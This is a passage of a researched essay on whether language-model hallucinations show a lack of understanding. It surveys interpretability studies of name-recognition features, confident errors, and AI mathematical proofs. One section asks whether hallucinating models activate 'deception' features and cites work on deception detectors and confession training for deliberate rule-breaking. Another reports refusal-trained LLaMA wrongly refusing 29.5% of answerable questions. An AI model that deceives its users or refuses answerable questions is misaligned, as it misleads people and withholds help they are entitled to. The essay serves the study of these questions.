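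The newest models may have better signals of whether their answers are correct than the models in those studies. Gemini 4 Carbon had a low error rate on Artificial Analysis' benchmark while answering most questions correctly, which would be hard to achieve if it could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. But the benchmark doesn't measure how many right answers the model withheld through caution.

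### Features that recognize names

Even a probe that transferred perfectly would not show that the model uses the information. For example, rare names often contain unusual combinations of tokens, and a probe could predict errors from these even if the model's later computation did not depend on them. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

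*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items features and label each one by the texts in which it is active.

The team asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for features that were active almost only on one group. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers of the network and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the made-up player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

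Ferrando and colleagues turned a feature up by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's internal state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question. Turning up the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Turning up the "known" feature reduced them only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise said it could not identify. The team compared these effects with those of randomly chosen features to check whether any large disturbance would have the same effects.

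They also found part of the mechanism. When the model answers a question about LeBron James, later parts of the network attend to his name and extract facts associated with it. The "unknown" feature reduces this attention, and the "known" feature increases it.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features changed the chat model's behavior. This suggests that pretraining had already produced a signal for familiar names and that post-training connected it to refusal. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's "I don't know" is always an empty phrase. However, the interventions were very large, roughly twice the size of the internal state they altered, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

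Anthropic found a similar circuit in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and that features for familiar people and topics suppress this group. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologizes that it cannot find a record of Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, when asked the same question about him.

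When the researchers turned on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. They had produced a hallucination by making an unknown name register as known. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes expressed doubt about one of the most famous athletes in the world, replying with a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

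Some of their experiments failed. Turning on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the changes that did work were again large compared with normal activity. Their tools gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. The experiments are good evidence that this circuit exists and affects some answers, but they don't show how many hallucinations it explains.

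### Familiar names and false answers

A model can also recognize a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their less famous coauthors, it said it could not name one. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for the Karpathy question, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model seems to have treated the question as one it could answer because it recognized Karpathy's name.

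Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this is a general weakness, because a model's internal state mostly reflects whether it is recalling something, and recall can produce falsehoods. For example, "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The process behind that error would be much the same as the one that produces correct answers about him.

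They tested this on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B with 12,293 prompts built from facts in Wikidata, an open database. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the point where the model answers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant the error depended on associations with the name. They called such errors associated hallucinations and the rest unassociated.

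| What the detector used | AUROC, unassociated | AUROC, associated |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA's internal state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Mistral's internal state at the last token | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability LLaMA gave its answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The probability that LLaMA assigned to an associated answer therefore did not indicate whether the answer was true. Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of questions that led to associated errors. It also wrongly refused 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised refusals of questions that led to them to only 33%.

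The way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors somewhat favors this result. They counted an error as associated only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, so associated errors were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. They acknowledge this, and found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the process. But only 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated, and an AUROC of 0.69 is clearly better than chance. The experiments therefore show that the signal is poor for a minority of errors. These errors matter because they are concentrated among popular subjects, which people ask about most.

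Marcus's example of Harry Shearer's nationality may well be an error of this kind, though nobody has run the test on the model that wrote the biography. If it is, Marcus chose the kind of error for which his claim about truth and falsehood is closest to being right.

### Certain and wrong

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty when it demonstrably has the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then put them in different prompts. One prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and contained small mistakes.

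Under these prompts, Mistral, Llama and Gemma models got some of the questions wrong. For Mistral, between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and the results for the other models were similar. The team measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. None of the three measures caught all of the errors. The Gemma model with 27 billion parameters did no better than the one with 9 billion.

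The same confident errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. With Llama on TriviaQA, the confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors. Instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, made errors more confident. Under the child prompt, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

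In the Alice and Bob prompt, Alice is the smarter student, passing takes only two right answers out of four, and Bob will try his best. A model might therefore have Bob get something wrong just because that continues the story well. The child prompt doesn't invite this, so story continuation cannot explain all the results.

The experiment weakens the argument from hallucination in one way and supports it in another. It shows that a false answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact, because here the fact was available under a slightly different prompt. It also shows that a model can be certain of a false answer even when it has the fact. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty from the models' outputs, so a signal deeper in the network might still have distinguished some of these errors from correct answers.

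### Doubt that never reaches the answer

The studies so far test whether a signal exists. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that signal affects what a model writes. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no post-training, and compared its perplexity on real and invented historical events. Perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)), where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 30 equally likely tokens.

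Across 92 prompts of each type, perplexity averaged 31 for real events and 75 for invented ones. It was highest, at 133, for real events with an invented detail added, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination of 1057 and presenting the art of flying. The full sentences about real events appeared at most once in the training data, so the model had not simply memorized them.

None of this surprise led the model to express doubt. Phrases such as "not known" or "never heard of" appeared in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. The reason seems to be a convention of the texts, in which officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model had learned the formula as a matter of style. (Chen and colleagues treat this reversal as only suggestive, since it rests on seven snapshots of one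 training run.)

In repeat tests on English and Japanese models, six of the eight separated real from invented history, but none expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. GPT-2 XL, an English model from 2019, completed a sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion people".

The first half of this result is weaker than it looks, because perplexity measures how unexpected a text is, and a sentence about a poet presenting the art of flying is unexpected as well as false. A true but surprising event might score just as high. The second half is more convincing, although the largest model had only 1.56 billion parameters and the researchers detected doubt by counting phrases. A model that only imitates text will hedge where writers hedge, and writers do not know what the model is unsure of. Post-training has to link the model's hedging to its own uncertainty, as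 it apparently did in Gemma and Claude.

Language models often express their uncertainty poorly. Yona and colleagues point to evidence that current models typically sound sure even when they would give a different answer on another try. They propose training models for "faithful uncertainty", which means that the uncertainty a model expresses should match its internal uncertainty. A model with 60% confidence in an answer should give the answer and express doubt about it. This is easier than detecting whether the answer is true, because the model only has to report its own confidence. It would also keep correct answers that would be lost if the model abstained when unsure.

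The proposal has two problems. A model might learn to hedge whenever a rare name appears, without using its internal confidence, so researchers would have to check what causes the hedging. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found would also remain. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will reduce them.

### Whether hallucinating models show signs of deception

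The writer Scott Alexander goes further in the Astral Codex Ten essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. He says that when researchers observe a model while it hallucinates, it "activates features related to deception", and he takes this as evidence that the model knows it is guessing. Alexander does not name the study, the model or the features, so the claim needs support from elsewhere.

Researchers label a feature inside a model by looking at texts in which it is active, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that these short labels are very rough. A feature labeled "deception" might also respond to fiction, bluffing or guesswork. Testing whether it detects lying requires examples that are definitely lies and examples that are definitely honest, and Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have enough of them.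 *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that earlier tests often missed the distinction at issue here, confusing a model's lack of knowledge with active deception.

Some evidence also suggests that hallucinations are not lies. In the Karpathy example, Lindsey and colleagues traced the false answer to features that signaled a known answer, which explains the error without an intention to mislead. Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which developers trained models to confess when they had deliberately broken rules. The training worked for those violations but did not carry over to hallucinations, as one would expect if hallucinations were not deliberate.

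Alexander dropped the word "lies" from his title after friends objected. His milder claim, that a model often gives its best guess while registering that the guess is probably wrong, has much better support. It fits the scattered birthdays and most of the errors that Cheang and colleagues studied, but not the confident errors.

### From a signal to understanding

Marcus's claim is too strong if it means that nothing inside a model varies with whether its answer is right. One can still defend the weaker claim that no known signal reliably separates true answers from false ones across subjects, and that the best signals are weakest when a false answer comes from a strong association.

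Neither version settles whether models understand. Information about reliability can be present without the model using it, as in the Classical Chinese model, whose perplexity rose while its prose stayed confident. A model can also use this information without understanding much, just as a spell-checker can underline "Batkin" but not "Jordan" without understanding basketball. Claude's name-recognition circuit does more, since it helps determine whether the model answers or declines, but telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones takes much less understanding than knowing what a basketball player is.

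## Whether a system that understands could still fabricate

Written out in full, the popular argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models fabricate, which means that they state invented facts as true.
2. A system that understood would not fabricate.
3. Therefore, language models do not understand.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and almost nobody disputes that models fabricate. People who use the argument usually don't state the other premise, that a system with understanding would not fabricate. DeLong, for instance, went straight from an invented fantasy novel to the conclusion that language models are not minds.

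The hidden premise doesn't specify what the system understands. A mathematician who invents the date of a battle still understands algebra. The premise is more plausible when limited to one subject, so that a system that understood court cases would not invent any. Even then, understanding isn't enough, because the system also has to notice that it has no real case to cite and prefer leaving a gap to filling it. A law student who bluffs in an exam knows what a court case is and knows that none has come to mind, but invents one because a blank answer earns no marks.

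A more defensible premise is that a system with understanding would fabricate much less often than one without it. Suppose someone gives a model a 50% chance of understanding, and expects 90% of systems without understanding to fabricate but only 10% of systems with it. After seeing the model fabricate, they should think it lacks understanding with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. Now suppose that training rewards guessing so strongly that 80% of systems with understanding would fabricate too. The probability falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, so the fabrication is very weak evidence of that lack. The percentages are made up, but they show that the argument depends on how a system with understanding would behave after the same training.

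### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals face a similar problem, because a creature can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. They distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, from performance, what the creature does on a particular occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers should apply the distinction to machines too.

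Native speakers of English occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday", though they know how to conjugate "swim". Babies drop their favorite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them puppet shows, babies stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised.

Used carelessly, the distinction between competence and performance could excuse any failure. To guard against this, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the failure goes away. For example, chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but this might only be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. So researchers placed a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which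 is fairly good evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Some hallucinations are failures of performance by this test. Simhi and colleagues found questions that a model answered correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another, so the model had the fact even when it answered wrongly. DeepSeek-V3's error about Kalai's birthday is different, because the model very probably did not have the date. It also either failed to detect that it lacked the date or detected this and answered anyway. Neither failure has much to do with whether the model understands what a birthday is.

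In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to models in only one direction. Researchers readily point out that a good score doesn't prove competence, but seldom add that a bad score doesn't disprove it. Millière and Rathkopf call this omission auxiliary oversight, and they describe several factors that can make a competent model score badly.

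A test may demand more than the ability it is meant to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a model can keep track of what a mistaken character thinks. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format and still give the right completion a higher probability. A model may also have too little room to compute, so that it fails a problem when it has to answer at once but solves it when it can write out the steps. One mechanism may also interfere with another. In a small network that learned modular addition (the kind people do on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2), memorized answers still caused mistakes after a general method for adding was in place.

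At least some hallucinations seem to occur when one mechanism in a model interferes with another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names could suppress the model's default refusal, and the model then credited Karpathy with a paper he did not write. This error came from the mechanism that controls whether the model answers, so it is hardly evidence about whether the model could follow the paper's argument.

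People who excuse human mistakes as performance errors, but count every mistake by a model against its competence, are unfairly comparing the model with an idealized person. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to tests of grammar, where critics may expect near-perfect scores from a network while ignoring the mistakes people make.

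### A system that never hallucinates and understands nothing

A lack of fabrication isn't reliable evidence of understanding either. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates as long as the stored answers are right, but nobody would think it understands chemistry.

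A critic can fairly object that a lookup table is nothing like a chatbot. A system that answered open-ended questions about nearly everything and still almost never made anything up would be much more impressive. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this is hard for anything that learns from examples. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or leave out some valid responses. The lookup table avoids errors by leaving out nearly all of them.

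The same thing happens on a smaller scale in Artificial Analysis's rankings. Command A+ has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 14%, but is not listed among the leaders in accuracy or net score. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, has a far higher hallucination rate. Measuring understanding by hallucination rate would therefore place Command A+ far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, even though Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly.

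### Whether people do it all the time

Hinton defends language models by disputing the unstated premise that a system that understands would not fabricate. In a talk in Toronto, he said that confabulations are exactly what people produce and that "we do it all the time". If people understand things and also fabricate, then fabrication does not prove a lack of understanding.

Hinton gave Marcus as an example, saying that Marcus did not know how neural networks work and was making up an explanation in which they paste together stored text. This is a poor example, because Marcus replied that he had never claimed networks literally store text and that "pastiche" was an analogy. Even if Hinton had described Marcus's view correctly, holding a wrong theory about a machine is an ordinary mistake, which is very different from inventing a court case.

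Someone with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, may describe in detail a journey that never took place, without intending to deceive. The same person may still hold a sensible conversation about the things in the room. One such case refutes the claim that understanding rules out fabrication.

Marcus answers that, disorders aside, people forget where they put their keys, lie, and argue badly, but rarely make things up wholesale. He had never met anyone who would falsely claim he had a pet chicken, except as a joke. He adds that one kind of error can have many causes, so similar errors in humans and machines don't show that the causes are the same. *Humans versus Machines* lists causes of human falsehoods, such as financial interests, drugs and mental illness, that have no counterpart in a language model.

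Marcus is right that healthy people rarely do this, and that supports the weaker premise. If people who understand a subject seldom fabricate, a system that does so regularly is at least unlike them. But his point about causes also weakens his own use of hallucination as evidence. If different mechanisms can produce the same error, an invented chicken is no more evidence of a lack of understanding than of a humanlike mind.

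A nonhuman mechanism is not a defect in itself. Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" to mean the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem in an unfamiliar way. They would ask how general the method is. A strange algorithm that can add any two numbers counts as competence at addition, but a giant table of memorized sums does not, because it is useless for any sum outside the table.

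Marcus also argues that human errors do not excuse machine errors, since the goal is to build machines that reason reliably rather than share our failings. This is a good reason to be dissatisfied with current models, but it has little bearing on what they understand.

### Guessing without shame

In an essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that people fabricate much less than language models do because they feel shame, which he writes that models lack. At school he guessed on multiple-choice tests, but he never wrote "Thomas Edison" when he did not know who had invented something, although he puts the chance of that being right at 10%. He then imagines a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin but writes an essay on it anyway, crediting Edison, dating the invention to 1910, explaining that it made gin cheaper because cotton replaced juniper berries, and citing a historian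 named John Smith. One of Alexander's classmates did something like this in a presentation, and it was so embarrassing that Alexander still remembers it years later.

If Alexander is right, people and models differ mainly in how heavily they are penalized for a bad guess. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, while developers mostly evaluate models with exams. If people rarely fabricate, then, it would be partly because of social penalties, and we couldn't use their behavior to predict how a system with understanding would behave without those penalties.

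The cotton gin essay is aimed at people who think hallucination is too bizarre a failure for anything like a normal mind. It answers them well, since a normal student could write it. But that student knows nothing about the cotton gin. A teacher who read the essay would be right to conclude that the student hadn't studied, but not that the student couldn't think.

Alexander's account of training is less convincing. He writes that training rewards correct guesses and does not punish incorrect ones. This is true of binary grading but not of pretraining, where a model's loss is −log p if it gave probability p to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Any probability a model gives to wrong tokens is unavailable for the right one, so pretraining rewards spreading probability over the possible answers according to how likely each one is. The fabrication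 appears when the software picks one of those answers and presents it as a plain statement.

He also concludes that models are smart enough to understand the game they are playing. That doesn't follow, because training that rewards guesses would produce guessing even in a system that understood nothing. The comparison with students shows that understanding and fabrication are compatible, but showing that a model has any understanding requires other evidence, most obviously its successes.

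### Strong reasoning alongside invented facts

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, and OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later. The conjecture is that, for some polynomials of a certain natural kind, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute them grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables.

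*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced roughly 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge considers the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. If he is right, the model can't simply have copied the proof from its training data.

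Public rankings of hallucination cover models that people outside the company can test, so they include no figure for this one. A much smaller model allows a direct comparison. The model that Arora and colleagues trained on mathematics gave far fewer wrong answers on the AIME competition when its instructions were to avoid guessing, and it still got nearly as many right. Someone who judged its mathematical ability by its wrong answers would have reached two very different verdicts on the same model. (These were wrong solutions and not invented facts, but they came from the same willingness to guess.)

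Competence and fabrication appear together more visibly in legal work. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis's benchmark of tasks from legal practice, gives no credit to work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination. The rule matters only if work that meets every criterion sometimes contains one.

### What the proof checker contributes

Sceptics reply that the mathematics is reliable because of the tools around the model. When OpenAI released a large set of results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the new system could be a real step toward artificial general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where software can check the answers. He complained that nobody could tell which, because OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate.

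After the Riemann proof in November, Marcus stressed how much it relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people had written over several years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an astonishing feat of brute force that did not generalize to much else.

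Lean makes a proof reliable by rejecting invalid steps, but it doesn't find the proof. Many valid steps lead nowhere, so something has to choose the ones that lead to the theorem. With ten valid choices at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try blindly. Marcus rightly pointed out that Alpöge did much of the choosing in the Riemann proof. Human guidance is a less plausible explanation for the VP ≠ VNP proof if Anthropic's researchers helped only with the presentation.

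Marcus's question about the failure rate is the better objection. Suppose the model proposed a thousand false intermediate results for every true one. Lean would have rejected the false ones, and the finished proof would look the same. That failure rate would justify his distrust of a model that works without a checker. It would also mean that the same system fabricated constantly and still found a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 47 years, which would count against the view that fabrication rules out reasoning.

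Others object to the proofs themselves. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and understanding, and that the AI proofs have not. But what readers learn from a proof is a separate question from what the model understood in finding it. Still, the Riemann proof runs to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary. A proof like that looks more like brute force than a 70-page paper does.

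A system can also be right for the wrong reasons, so Millière and Rathkopf hold that later findings can overturn evidence from successes as well as failures. The proofs therefore don't establish that any model understands mathematics, but they make it very hard to argue that inventing facts shows that a model can't reason.

### The version of the argument that survives

A narrower version of the hidden premise is defensible. A system that reliably knew a set of facts, kept good track of what it knew, and had learned to admit gaps would seldom invent facts of that kind. If a model often does, it must fail at least one of those conditions. To find out which, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle, as Nim's teachers did. They can change the prompt or reward the model for abstaining.

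If a chatbot kept inventing court cases after its developer had removed every incentive to guess, the best explanation would be that it had not reliably learned the case law and could not detect the gaps. That would be a serious failing in a legal research tool, and a lawyer could decide to stop using it without settling whether it understands anything.

The same inventions would be weak evidence about how well the chatbot reasons, for instance whether it could find the flaw in a contract it was given. Some errors bear directly on reasoning, such as explaining a rule of chess correctly and then breaking it, or justifying a step in a proof with a theorem that does not exist. For a critic who doubts that models can reason, these errors are better evidence than false birthdays.

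None of this touches Bender's argument from linguistic form, which does not depend on hallucinations and loses nothing as they become rarer.
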